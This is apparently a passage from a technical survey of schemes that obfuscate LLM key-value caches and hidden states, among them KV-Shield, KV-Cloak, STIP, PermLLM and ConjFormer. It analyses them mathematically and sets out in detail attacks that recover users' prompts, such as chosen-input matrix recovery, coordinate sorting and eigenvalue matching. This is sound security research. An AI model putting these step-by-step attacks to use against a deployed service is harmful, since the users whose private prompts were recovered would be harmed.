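| 768 | 15.75 s | 0.9 s |
| 3,584 | 71.44 s | 3.7 s |
| 4,096 | 84.22 s | 4.3 s |

At these speeds, LLaMA2-7B, which has a dimension of 4,096 and 32 layers, would take 45 minutes to start and then more than two minutes to produce each token. Yang and colleagues estimate a start-up delay of five minutes for a model with more than 20 layers, but that fits only the smallest dimension in the table. They acknowledge that users would not accept even five minutes and that restoring the results is too slow for real-time use.

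The timings probably reflect how the test was run more than the work of permutation itself. Permuting the weights took about 20 milliseconds per row at all three sizes, although the largest matrix's rows are more than five times as long as the smallest's. This suggests that most of the time went on fixed overhead per row, not on moving numbers. The defender could also avoid the runtime step by folding $P^\top$ into the output projection, as the identity for values allows. The TEE would then have nothing to do while the model runs.

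Yang and colleagues chose permutation after rejecting fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate on data without decrypting it. At dimension 4,096, a single attention step took 0.18 milliseconds unencrypted, 25.6 seconds with one homomorphic library and 867 seconds with another. Restoring a permuted result took 4.3 seconds, so the prototype was only about six times faster than the quicker library.

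KV-Shield's developers state that an attacker who obtains the permuted cache cannot recreate the conversation, but they did not run an attack to check. Luo and colleagues argue that the claim is wrong, because a permutation leaves a vector's mean, spread and largest value unchanged. In a collision attack, the attacker could sort the coordinates of the stolen vector and of the vector each guess produces, then compare the sorted lists. Luo and colleagues did not try this on KV-Shield, but Thomas and colleagues used the same comparison to recover text from permuted hidden states.

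*Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* describes another problem with permuting an open model's weights. The GPU must hold the permuted weights to use them, and each permuted column is an exact copy of a public one. An attacker who can read the weights on the GPU therefore only has to match the columns. The attacker in Yang and colleagues' paper sees only local memory, but a GPU often copies pieces of the weights there while it multiplies matrices.

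The input $x$ to each layer also stays unpermuted on the GPU, since KV-Shield permutes only the weights' outputs. This input is a rescaled hidden state, from which an attacker can reconstruct the prompt. KV-Shield therefore protects the prompt only if the attacker sees little beyond the cache.

Luo and colleagues' other main objection is that KV-Shield is incompatible with RoPE. Yang and colleagues leave RoPE out of their equations, although the LLaMA and Qwen models they discuss use it.

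### Which matrices work with RoPE

RoPE rotates each query and key after the projection and before the dot product. If $R_n$ is the rotation for position $n$, the model computes a key as $xW_k^\top R_n$. A matrix fused into the weights acts before the rotation and gives $xW_k^\top M_k R_n$. For a query at position $m$ and a key at position $n$, the score becomes

$$q\,(M_k^{-1})^\top R_m R_n^\top M_k^\top k^\top$$

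where $q$ and $k$ are the vectors before rotation. The two secret matrices are no longer next to each other. They cancel for all positions only if $M_k$ commutes with the rotations, meaning that $M_k R_n = R_n M_k$ for every $n$.

Faroz (2026), in *MeRoTune*, gives a short proof of which matrices do this. Consider a single pair of coordinates first, with

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} a & b \\ c & e \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & -\sin\theta \\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{pmatrix}$$

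Setting $MR$ equal to $RM$ and comparing entries gives $(b + c)\sin\theta = 0$ and $(a - e)\sin\theta = 0$. Unless $\theta$ is a multiple of 180 degrees, it follows that $b = -c$ and $e = a$, so

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} a & -c \\ c & a \end{pmatrix} = s\begin{pmatrix} \cos\varphi & -\sin\varphi \\ \sin\varphi & \cos\varphi \end{pmatrix}$$

This is a rotation by some angle $\varphi$ combined with a scaling by $s$.

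The remaining possibility is that $M_k$ mixes coordinates from different pairs. Treat each pair as a complex number $z$, so that RoPE multiplies it by $e^{i\beta}$ for each step in position. Any linear map from this pair to another has the form $z \mapsto uz + w\bar z$, where $\bar z$ is the complex conjugate. If RoPE turns the other pair at a rate $\alpha$, commuting with the rotations requires

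$$u\,e^{i\beta} = u\,e^{i\alpha}, \qquad w\,e^{-i\beta} = w\,e^{i\alpha}$$

RoPE's rates are all different and lie between 0 and 1 radian per position, so neither equation can hold unless $u$ and $w$ are both zero. A matrix that commutes with RoPE therefore cannot mix pairs. Luo and colleagues reach the same conclusion by solving the equations entry by entry. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) also shows that these transformations account for all the symmetry that RoPE leaves between queries and keys.

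A permutation fails this test. Suppose a pair of coordinates holds $q = (1, 2)$ and $k = (3, 1)$, and the tokens' positions turn the key by 90 degrees relative to the query. The correct score is $(1, 2)\cdot(-1, 3) = 5$. If the scheme first swaps the two coordinates of each vector, the query becomes $(2, 1)$ and the key $(1, 3)$. The 90-degree turn takes the key to $(-3, 1)$, and the score is $-5$. The score is wrong because a swap is a reflection, which reverses the direction of the rotation. (The wording of the theorem in FPTQuant mistakenly allows reflections too.) Moving a coordinate into a different pair also fails, because the coordinate then turns at the wrong rate. The only permutation that commutes with RoPE is the one that leaves every coordinate in place.

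KV-Shield could avoid this problem by permuting the table of rotation rates along with the coordinates. But the GPU would need the permuted table, and comparing it with the original rates, which are public and all different, would reveal the permutation.

The table below shows how much freedom remains in choosing the secret matrix for a head with 128 coordinates. A general rotation has $128 \times 127 / 2 = 8{,}128$ free parameters.

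| Type of matrix | Free parameters | Can be fused for keys with RoPE | Can be fused for values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any invertible matrix | 16,384 | No | Yes |
| Any rotation | 8,128 | No | Yes |
| Rotation and scaling of each pair | 128 | Yes | Yes |
| Rotation of each pair | 64 | Yes | Yes |
| Permutation | None (128! choices) | No | Yes |

Bento and Seabra left queries and keys unchanged because 64 angles were too few to be useful for quantization. For obfuscation, the bigger problem is that an attacker can solve for each angle separately. An attacker who knows that a pair was $(3, 1)$ before the transformation and $(-1, 3)$ after it can tell that the angle is 90 degrees. One known key therefore reveals all 64 angles, as long as none of its pairs is zero. One known vector would still leave a general rotation largely undetermined.

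RoPE does not act on values, so $M_v$ could be any invertible matrix. KV-Cloak nevertheless restricts it to rotations of coordinate pairs, as it does for keys. Yi and colleagues' attack relied on this restriction, and fusing the matrix into the weights did not stop it.

Other parts of a model can narrow the choice of matrices further. Some models, including the Qwen3 family, rescale each query and key to a standard size and then multiply every coordinate by its own learned constant before applying RoPE. A fused matrix must also commute with this step. Chen and colleagues show that, for typical constants, the only option left for each pair is to keep both signs or flip both, which leaves the size of every coordinate visible. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) describes an optional step that rescales each value before caching it, without learned constants. A rotation is compatible with that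 step because it preserves length, but a general invertible matrix is not.

RoPE is less restrictive in some models. In Gemma 4, the layers that attend to the whole text rotate only a quarter of the coordinate pairs, according to *Pipeline-Native Transformers*. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) note in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that more matrices commute with RoPE when several pairs share a rate. The unrotated pairs all have a rate of zero, so any invertible matrix acting on them commutes with RoPE. In a head with 128 coordinates, RoPE would leave 96 unrotated, and a scrambling rotation of those 96 would have 4,560 free parameters.

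A defender who wants a general matrix for the keys can apply it after RoPE instead. The cancellation is then exact for any invertible $M_k$, but the model has to multiply each new query and key by a matrix as it runs. Chen and colleagues accept this extra computation, which in Llama-3.1-8B would come to about 655,000 multiplications per token in each layer, roughly 3% of what the layer needs to compute its queries and keys. Applying a general matrix before RoPE and correcting for it later would take much more computation, because the correction depends on position and the model would have to repeat it for every cached key each time it generates a token.

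### Why a fixed secret falls to chosen inputs

All the transformations so far act on one token's vector at a time. A defence can also mix the tokens within a block. If $K$ is the matrix of keys or values in a block, with one row per token, the defence stores

$$K' = SKM$$

where $M$ mixes the coordinates within each row and the secret invertible matrix $S$ mixes the rows. For a block of 16 tokens, $S$ has 16 rows and 16 columns. The defender cannot fuse $S$ into the weights, because it combines different tokens and the weights act on each token separately. The server has to undo it before computing attention.

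Luo and colleagues considered this design as a starting point for KV-Cloak and rejected it, because it is insecure if $S$ and $M$ stay the same. The attacker submits two prompts and subtracts one protected block from the other:

$$K_1' - K_2' = S\,(K_1 - K_2)\,M$$

The attacker knows both prompts and has the public weights, so $K_1 - K_2$ is known. Only $S$ and $M$ are missing.

The attack is easiest to follow with first-layer values, which depend only on their own token. If the two prompts differ only in the token at position $j$, then $K_1 - K_2$ is zero except in row $j$, which we call $\delta$. The protected blocks then differ by $s_j\,(\delta M)$, where $s_j$ is the $j$-th column of $S$. Every column of this difference is a multiple of $s_j$, so the attacker learns the direction of $s_j$.

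Here is an example with two tokens and two coordinates. Let $M$ be the 90-degree rotation from before, and let

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad K_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad K_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The protected blocks look nothing like the originals, but their difference contains the second column of $S$:

$$K_1' - K_2' = \begin{pmatrix} -5 & 7 \\ -7 & 9 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} -5 & 5 \\ -7 & 6 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

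The attacker makes the same substitution at each position in turn. Since $\delta M$ is the same every time, the attacker gets all the columns of $S$ on a common scale. Undoing $S$ leaves $KM$, and since $K$ is known, the attacker can find $M$ by solving linear equations. A general $M$ with 128 rows requires 128 independent known vectors, which eight blocks can supply. One scale factor remains unknown because doubling $S$ and halving $M$ produces the same $K'$, but the attacker doesn't need it for the same reason. In principle, a few dozen protected blocks are enough for this attack.

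Luo and colleagues describe the attack slightly differently, using prompts whose difference is close to a matrix with a single non-zero entry. An attacker may not find tokens that do this, because the model determines the vectors. But the scheme is linear, so the attacker can get the same effect by adding and subtracting the results of ordinary prompts. Luo and colleagues put the work at $O(b^2d + bd^2)$ for a block of $b$ tokens with $d$ coordinates. For $b = 16$ and $d = 128$, the expression in brackets is about 295,000, which is trivial computation even when repeated for every head in every layer.

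KV-Shield is a special case in which $S$ is the identity matrix and $M$ is a permutation. An attacker who knows a single vector whose coordinates are all different can recover the permutation by seeing where each number has gone.

The defence needs something that changes from one block to the next. Larger secret matrices would not help much, since the attacker would only need more known vectors, and a fixed secret matrix added to each block would cancel out when the attacker subtracts one block from another. KV-Cloak keeps the fixed matrices but also puts the rows of each block in a fresh random order, so the difference between two protected blocks no longer corresponds to a difference the attacker knows.

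## How does KV-Cloak work, and how did its authors test it?

Luo, Shao and colleagues, a group from Zhejiang University and the technology company Huawei, presented KV-Cloak at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) in 2026. It keeps the two secret matrices of the design they had rejected, $K' = SKM$, and adds two more ingredients. A permutation matrix $P$ puts the rows of each block in a new random order. A matrix $A$ adds the marker, a set of numbers much larger than anything in an ordinary cache. The stored block is

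$$K' = SP(K + A)M$$

The scheme treats a block of values in the same way. If the defender has fused $M$ into the weights, the model produces $KM$ directly and the server only has to compute

$$K' = SP(KM + A)$$

In the second formula, $M$ no longer acts on the marker. Yi and colleagues examined the official code and found that it uses this order by default, even without fusion, so the steps below use the same order.

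### The four operations

KV-Cloak first applies the column transform $M$, which rotates each of the 64 coordinate pairs in a 128-coordinate key or value by a secret angle, using the same angles for every token. If the defender wants to fuse $M$ into the weights, few other transforms of the keys are compatible with RoPE.

The server then adds the marker. Luo and colleagues describe $A$ as a secret matrix with very large values in particular rows. In the code, $A$ has only one non-zero row, a vector $a$ of positive numbers that the server adds to a single token's vector.

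Next, $P$ shuffles the rows, including the marked one. The server draws a new $P$ for every block and keeps no record of it.

Finally, the row transform $S$ replaces each row with a weighted sum of all 16 rows, so no stored row corresponds to a single token and the marker is spread over the whole block.

| Operation | Effect on a block of 16 tokens | Secret | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column transform $M$ | Rotates 64 pairs of coordinates in every row | 64 angles | Same for every block |
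| Marker $A$ | Adds large values to one row | 128 numbers | Same for every block |
| Permutation $P$ | Reorders the rows | One of 16! orders | New for every block |
| Row transform $S$ | Mixes the rows with one another | 120 free parameters | Same for every block |

According to Yi and colleagues, the code generates $S$, $M$ and $a$ the first time it runs and then reuses them for each head. Only $P$ changes between blocks. Because of $P$, protecting the same prompt twice normally gives different results, whereas an unprotected cache would be nearly identical both times.

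### Why the server can leave the rows shuffled

The server never reverses $P$. An attention head computes a weighted sum over the earlier tokens, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. For any reordering $\pi$ of a block's tokens,

$$\sum_{j} a_{i\pi(j)}\, v_{\pi(j)} = \sum_{j} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

The server must shuffle a block's keys and values in the same way so that each key stays with its value. Attention scores depend on the distance between tokens, but RoPE has already rotated each key according to its position, and the key keeps that rotation wherever its row ends up. Luo and colleagues therefore call the order of the rows redundant.

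This works because every token in a stored block comes before the tokens that will attend to it. While the model processes the prompt, each token may attend only to earlier ones, so the server needs to know which tokens are earlier. The server finishes that calculation before it stores the block.

Shuffling limits how the server can reuse a block. If a new prompt matches an old one for only the first ten tokens of a 16-token block, the server cannot keep those ten rows and drop the other six, because the shuffle hides which rows belong to which tokens. This does not affect an engine that matches prefixes in whole blocks, but one that matches them more finely, as SGLang does, would reuse less of the cache.

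The shuffle also hides the order of the tokens in a block, but the first-layer keys still encode it. Each of these keys depends only on its token and position, so anyone who fully unscrambled them could work out where each token belonged. First-layer values don't encode position, so unscrambling them reveals only the tokens and their counts, not their order.

### What the marker is for

The server can use shuffled rows as they are, but shuffling with $P$ has no effect on a block whose rows are identical. When a prompt repeats a single token, all its first-layer values are the same, and the scheme reduces to the insecure $SKM$. Luo and colleagues noticed this problem and added the marker $A$ so that the rows would differ.

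But the server must later subtract $A$, and without a record of $P$ it cannot locate the marker's row. Luo and colleagues therefore make the marker large enough to recognise. They ran each model on about 100 words from Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" and recorded the largest absolute value in the key cache, $\theta$. They drew the marker's entries at random between $3\theta$ and $4\theta$, and did the same separately for the value cache.

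The margin is large enough to identify the marked row if ordinary entries are below $\theta$ before rotation. Rotating a pair of coordinates can increase their maximum size by at most a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, so ordinary entries stay below $1.41\theta$, while every entry in the marked row is at least $3\theta - 1.41\theta = 1.59\theta$. A text with larger cache values than the 100-word sample would narrow the gap, but the server can check all 128 entries of a row before deciding whether it is marked.

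Incomplete blocks need padding. A 50-token prompt fills three blocks and leaves two tokens for a fourth, whose other 14 rows contain padding. The shuffle scatters these rows among the real ones, so the padding must also be recognisable. Luo and colleagues set it to $1.5\theta$, between the largest ordinary entry and the smallest marked one.

The marker is also the reason KV-Cloak rotates values only in pairs, even though RoPE does not act on them. In the worst case, a general rotation of 128 coordinates could concentrate a vector's whole length in one entry, which could then reach $\sqrt{128}\,\theta$, or about $11.3\theta$, and the marker would no longer stand out. Luo and colleagues say they restricted the rotation because they need to recognise outliers, though elsewhere in the paper they call the value transform a general invertible matrix. A random rotation usually spreads large values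 out, so the worst case is very unlikely and the restriction probably gained the scheme little.

The marker is useful mainly because it lets any trusted machine with the fixed secrets recover any block without a separate record for it. Luo and colleagues present it as a way to avoid storing $P$, which saves very little space. The order of 16 rows fits in 8 bytes, compared with 4,096 bytes for the block itself at 16-bit precision.

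### One block from start to finish

Consider a block of four tokens with two coordinates each, in which the largest entry is 3. $M$ is the 90-degree rotation from the earlier examples, which turns $(x, y)$ into $(-y, x)$:

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 2 & 2 \\ 1 & 3 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad KM = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 3 \\ -2 & 2 \\ -3 & 1 \\ -2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The marker's entries must lie between 9 and 12, so let $a = (10, 11)$. The server adds $a$ to the first row, then draws a random order, here 3, 1, 4, 2:

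$$KM + A = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 14 \\ -2 & 2 \\ -3 & 1 \\ -2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P(KM + A) = \begin{pmatrix} -3 & 1 \\ 9 & 14 \\ -2 & -1 \\ -2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

To mix the rows, the server multiplies by an orthogonal matrix $S$:

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 & 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & -0.5 & 0.5 & -0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & -0.5 & -0.5 \\ 0.5 & -0.5 & -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad K' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 8 \\ -6 & -8 \\ 5 & 7 \\ -6 & -5 \end{pmatrix}$$

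The server discards the order and writes $K'$ to storage. Someone who reads $K'$ there cannot tell which rows were marked, because every row contains plus or minus half of the marker.

When a later request needs the block, the server multiplies $K'$ by $S^\top$ to recover $P(KM + A)$. After the rotation, no ordinary entry can exceed $3\sqrt{2}$, or about 4.2, so the row $(9, 14)$ must be the marked one. Subtracting $a$ from it gives $(-1, 3)$. The server now has all four rotated keys, still in the order 3, 1, 4, 2. If the defender has fused $M$ into the weights, the queries already have the matching rotation and attention can begin. Otherwise the server first rotates the keys back.

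### Where the server removes the scrambling

The server has to remove $S$ and $A$ from the stored block before it can run attention, because attention needs a separate score for each token and each stored row mixes all the tokens with part of the marker. To remove them, the server needs the secrets and memory that the attacker cannot read.

KV-Shield differs in this respect because its GPU computes attention directly on permuted vectors. In KV-Cloak, the GPU's memory holds $PKM$ during the calculation, or $PVM$ for the values $V$, and these have much weaker protection. A rotation leaves the length of each pair unchanged, so an attacker who could read the first-layer values at this stage could calculate the 64 pair lengths for every token in the vocabulary and use them to identify the victim's tokens. With fusion, the modified weights on the GPU must also stay secret.

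KV-Cloak therefore protects a cache in storage or in transit, but not computation on an untrusted GPU. Luo and colleagues treat the service provider as the attacker, so the provider's machines need a protected area, such as a TEE that includes the GPU, to hold the secrets and run the model. In their accuracy test, one simulated machine processed the prompt and protected its cache, and a second removed the protection before generating the answer.

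### Parameters and paged storage

Luo and colleagues chose orthogonal matrices for both $S$ and $M$ to avoid losing precision. Applying and undoing an orthogonal matrix does not magnify rounding errors, whereas inverting an arbitrary matrix can magnify them badly. They also kept the marker and the padding as small as they could, because adding a large number to a small one loses some of the small one's digits. The code generates $S$ by filling a matrix with Gaussian random numbers and extracting an orthogonal matrix from it with a QR decomposition. An optional setting also scales the coordinates.

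They tested blocks of 16, 32 and 64 tokens, which are common sizes in serving engines. The protected matrix has the same shape as the original, so it fits into the space that the engine sets aside for one head of a block. In the example on the documentation page for vLLM's *paged attention*, that space holds 2,048 numbers.

KV-Cloak can also recover each block without using any other block, so the engine's memory manager can move, copy, swap out or share protected blocks just as it does ordinary ones. Luo and colleagues measured KV-Cloak in a separate PyTorch implementation and argued that this design would let it work in vLLM. Yi and colleagues later connected the official code to a running vLLM engine to attack KV-Cloak, and the code protected the engine's caches as intended.

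### The argument from the number of shuffles

The attack on $SKM$ subtracts one protected block from another. With a fresh shuffle in each block, and leaving the marker aside, the difference becomes

$$K_1' - K_2' = S\,(P_1K_1 - P_2K_2)\,M$$

The attacker knows $K_1$ and $K_2$ but not the order in which each block's rows were shuffled. Since $S$ is also unknown, the attacker can treat $SP_1$ as a single unknown matrix and guess only the order of the second block relative to the first. A block of $b$ rows has $b!$ possible orders. Luo and colleagues argue that shuffling makes it $b!$ times harder to match known prompts to protected blocks.

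For 16 tokens,

$$16! = 20{,}922{,}789{,}888{,}000 \approx 2 \times 10^{13}$$

A 16-token block has 16! possible orders, or about $2^{44}$, which is small by the standards of modern ciphers. The shortest AES key has $2^{128}$ possibilities. A computer that tested a billion orders per second would try all 16! in under six hours. Larger blocks have far more possible orders, about $2.6 \times 10^{35}$ for 32 tokens and $1.3 \times 10^{89}$ for 64. An attacker who had to guess the orders of several 16-token blocks together would also face a much longer search, because each additional block multiplies the number of combinations by 16!.

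All of these figures measure how much work guessing takes, so they matter only if the attacker has no better method, which Luo and colleagues do not prove. Their name for $P$, a "one-time pad", is misleading because a fresh permutation hides only the order of the rows. A true one-time pad combines a message with a random key of the same length, never reuses that key, and provably hides everything about the message except its length.

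The count of 16! also assumes that every order produces a different block. In first-layer values, two occurrences of the same token have identical rows, so swapping them changes nothing. A block in which "the" occurs three times has only a sixth as many distinguishable orders, again ignoring the marker. If all 16 tokens are the same, only the marker's position can vary, which leaves 16 possibilities. Yi and colleagues' successful attack relies on this case.

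### How the three attacks fared

Luo and colleagues tested KV-Cloak by repeating their inversion, collision and injection attacks on protected caches. They used six of the models from their earlier experiments, including the fine-tuned Llama for which the attacker has only the original weights. The table gives the BERTScores, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

| Attack and layer | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | LLaMA-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B |
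|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion, first | 0.085 | 0.088 | 0.091 | 0.099 | 0.076 | 0.093 |
| Collision, first | 0.072 | 0.069 | 0.070 | 0.069 | 0.069 | 0.070 |
| Collision, middle | 0.074 | 0.070 | 0.069 | 0.069 | 0.069 | 0.070 |
| Collision, last | 0.069 | 0.069 | 0.071 | 0.070 | 0.069 | 0.069 |
| Calibrated collision, first | 0.051 | 0.033 | 0.036 | 0.112 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
| Calibrated collision, middle | 0.051 | 0.033 | 0.036 | 0.112 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
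| Calibrated collision, last | 0.051 | 0.033 | 0.036 | 0.113 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
| Injection, all layers | 0.079 | 0.088 | 0.082 | 0.075 | 0.084 | 0.088 |

Under KV-Cloak, every score lay between 0.033 and 0.113. Inversion had already scored below 0.1 on the plain caches of three of these models, so the defence made no real difference there. But calibrated collision had scored at least 0.983 on the unprotected caches of the five models whose weights the attacker had. With KV-Cloak, ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, never exceeded 0.068. Luo and colleagues conclude that KV-Cloak reduces the reconstructions to "random noise". They also plotted the distances that the collision attack measures in the last layer of Llama-3.2-1B. The distances for right and wrong tokens were clearly separated in the plain cache but overlapped completely under KV-Cloak.

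For comparison, Luo and colleagues tested a defence based on differential privacy, which adds Gaussian noise to the cache. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can change the output. The parameter $\epsilon$ sets this limit, with smaller values giving more privacy, and researchers usually regard values around 1 as strong. Luo and colleagues used $\epsilon = 10^8$ because stronger noise ruined the model's answers. At that level the formal guarantee offers no meaningful protection, and calibrated collision still scored between 0.973 and 1.000 on Llama-3.2-1B. KV-Cloak clearly beats this defence, but almost any scheme that hid the cached values would also beat it.

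### The attacker missing from the test

The three attacks were designed for plain caches, and none of them includes a step to undo the scrambling. A collision attack compares each guess with a row, but under KV-Cloak that row is a mixture of 16 tokens and part of a marker, so even the right guess does not match. The calibrated scores are nearly identical at all three layers of every model, which suggests that the attack returned much the same text whichever layer it was given.

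The rejected design $SKM$ would almost certainly have passed the same test, because it also mixes the rows and the coordinates, which is enough to defeat an attacker who compares plain entries with scrambled ones. Yet Luo and colleagues, who designed it, had explained how to break it with chosen inputs. Low scores against these three attacks are therefore not enough to show that a scheme is secure.

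A more informative test would have used an attacker who knows how KV-Cloak works, lacks only its secrets, and chooses prompts to expose them. Cryptographers routinely assume that attackers know a scheme's design, because designs rarely stay secret for long, and KV-Cloak's code is public. Luo and colleagues considered chosen inputs only to calibrate the collision threshold and to show why $SKM$ fails, and did not try them against the finished scheme. They also recognized that repeated tokens endanger the shuffle and relied on the marker to address this, but did not test whether an attacker could exploit the marker itself.

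Yi and colleagues tested that attacker. By submitting prompts that repeat one token, they worked out the matrices that KV-Cloak reuses, undid the scrambling and identified every token in the blocks they tested. They sent KV-Cloak's developers a detailed report on 3 November 2026, and the developers acknowledged the vulnerability two weeks later.

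## Do other obfuscation schemes hold up better?

Yi and colleagues' attack on KV-Cloak depends on the matrices that the scheme reuses from block to block. Other schemes use different operations and change their secrets at different times, so this attack does not apply to them directly. How much they leak depends on which recognisable quantities their operations leave unchanged.

Most of these schemes also have a harder task than KV-Cloak, which leaves the model's calculations to a trusted machine. STIP, PermLLM, GELO, ConjFormer and AloePri let an untrusted machine do some or all of those calculations on scrambled data, so the attacker sees intermediate results that KV-Cloak's attacker never does.

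### Permutations keep the numbers

An attacker can get around a permutation by sorting each vector's coordinates, as with KV-Shield. Suppose a token's vector is $(3, 1, -2)$ and the attacker sees the permuted version, $(1, -2, 3)$. If the attacker guesses the right token, both vectors sort to $(-2, 1, 3)$. A wrong guess with the vector $(2, 0, -1)$ sorts to $(-1, 0, 2)$, which differs from the target by 1 in each place. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, so two different tokens' sorted lists are very unlikely to match by chance.

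In *Hidden No More* (ICML 2025), Thomas and colleagues recovered text from hidden states whose rows, coordinates, or both had been shuffled. The attacker finds one token at a time, as in the collision attack on plain caches. If the scheme has shuffled the coordinates, the attacker sorts the values in each vector before comparing them. If it has shuffled the rows, the attacker compares each guess with every row. For 16 rows, that means at most 16 times as many comparisons, although the rows have $16!$ possible orders.

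The attacker needs the model's weights to compute the hidden state for each guess. This matters for STIP, a scheme by Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (*STIP*, 2026) that involves three parties: a developer who owns the model, a cloud company that runs it, and a user. The developer permutes the rows and columns of every weight matrix, rescales the numbers, and sends only the result to the cloud company. The user gets only the permutations for the first and last layers, which are enough to scramble a prompt and unscramble the answer. Four simple operations run in a TEE to protect the model from theft. The developer knows all the permutations, so the scheme assumes that the developer and the cloud company do not collude.

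As with KV-Shield, an attacker who knows the original weights can find the permutations. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* raises this objection to the 2023 version of STIP. Yuan and colleagues have proprietary models in mind, whose original weights the cloud company doesn't have. But the two services they describe from their own experience, a campus chatbot and an assistant for cars, both use models fine-tuned from public ones. A fine-tuned model often stays close to its original, so comparing the permuted weights with the public ones might still reveal the permutations.

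Yuan and colleagues argue that STIP is secure partly because they can bound the distance correlation between the original and scrambled data, which measures how strongly one depends on the other. A low correlation does not rule out the sorting attack, which works even when the two vectors look unrelated before sorting. STIP also ran for three months on a 70-billion-parameter model, adding 12% to latency, and the team received no reports of privacy incidents. The lack of reports is weak evidence of security, because a cloud operator could decode prompts without users noticing.

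PermLLM, from 2024, uses permutation for only part of the calculation. According to *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)*, the user and the model's provider split each number into two random-looking shares that add up to the original, and each calculates with one share. This standard cryptographic technique, called secret sharing, suits matrix multiplication but is slow for functions such as the one that rescales attention scores. The user does those steps on the real numbers in a shuffled order, with a new shuffle each time. Because the user already knows the prompt, secret sharing protects the prompt and the shuffle mainly protects the provider. The PermLLM paper's title gives a time of "within 3 seconds" for inference over a wide-area network, which is far slower than ordinary inference.

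Yi and colleagues tested PermLLM and Thomas and colleagues' row-shuffling code on prompts made of one special token followed by copies of a single ordinary token. The row-shuffling code produced only $b$ different outputs for a block of $b$ rows, one for each position of the special token. PermLLM also shuffles the coordinates within each row, which keeps the raw outputs distinct, but sorting the values in each row again left only $b$ arrangements.

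Yi and colleagues did not recover a full secret from either the row-shuffling code or PermLLM. Unlike KV-Cloak, the row-shuffling code does not reuse secret matrices across different people's prompts, and PermLLM keeps changing its permutations.

Thomas and colleagues' own defence, Cascade, divides a prompt's tokens among several machines instead of relying on scrambling. No machine then has a complete beginning from which to guess the next token, and each missing token multiplies the number of possible beginnings by the size of the vocabulary. Cascade requires that the machines' operators not pool their data. Splitting also cannot hide first-layer values from the machine that holds them, because an attacker can look them up without any context.

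### Rotations keep lengths and angles

A rotation changes the individual numbers, so sorting no longer helps, but it preserves the geometry. If the vectors are the rows of a matrix $X$, their Gram matrix $XX^\top$ contains the dot product of every pair of rows, with the squared lengths on the diagonal. Rotating every row by the same $M$ leaves it unchanged:

$$(XM)(XM)^\top = XMM^\top X^\top = XX^\top$$

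A scheme can hide these entries by also mixing the rows with a secret orthogonal matrix $S$. The Gram matrix then becomes $SXX^\top S^\top$, which has different entries but the same eigenvalues. These are a set of numbers, one per row, that describe how far a matrix stretches space in different directions. For example, let

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & -0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad SX = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

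The Gram matrices before and after mixing are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 5 \\ 5 & 10 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{and} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 13 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and both have the eigenvalues 13.09 and 1.91. An attacker with a list of possible texts can compute the eigenvalues for each one and choose the closest match, without knowing $S$ or $M$ and without submitting any prompts.

Yi and colleagues tried this on a scheme that rotates both rows and columns and also rescales the rows. The rescaling changes the eigenvalues, so the match is no longer exact. They hid the first 16-token block of each of 602 real prompts among 99 decoys. The table shows how often each method picked the right block.

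| What the attacker compared | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues of the Gram matrix | 258 of 602 (43%) | 402 of 602 (67%) |
| Sorted lengths of the rows | 30 of 602 (5%) | 176 of 602 (29%) |
| Vectors after undoing a rotation estimated from public sentences | 75 of 602 (12%) | 13 of 602 (2%) |
| Nothing (random guess) | 1% | 1% |

The decoys were random sequences of tokens, which are probably easier to rule out than plausible prompts. Many of the prompts also began the same way, so fewer than 300 of the 602 blocks were distinct for each model. The method can only choose from a list and cannot rebuild unknown text, but it could confirm which of a few standard forms or documents a user had submitted.

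### ConjFormer

*Privacy from Symmetry* (Yukhimchuk, Shulga et al., 2026) proposes ConjFormer, which uses rotations to protect computation on an untrusted server. The user's computer turns the tokens into vectors, multiplies them by a secret rotation and sends them to the server. The server runs all the layers on the rotated vectors, using model weights that the user has transformed to match, and returns a rotated result. The user's computer reverses the rotation and chooses the next token.

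An ordinary model would give wrong answers under a general rotation, because its normalization step multiplies each coordinate by a different learned constant. ConjFormer uses one constant for all coordinates, which makes the step compatible with any rotation. Two parts of the model still limit the choice of matrix. The feed-forward step between attention layers applies a function to each coordinate separately, so only a permutation works inside it. In models with RoPE, the matrix for queries and keys can again only rotate coordinate pairs.

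Yukhimchuk and colleagues report that an attacker can identify nearly every token by matching vector lengths if the user keeps the public model's embedding table, which lists the vector for each token. They therefore have the user fine-tune the model in private and keep the new table secret. They trained at a high learning rate to move the weights away from the public version, after which matching by length recovered no tokens. ConjFormer's security thus depends on this private training as well as on the secret rotation. Yukhimchuk and colleagues also report that after fine-tuning, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was at most 0.4% higher than an ordinary model's.

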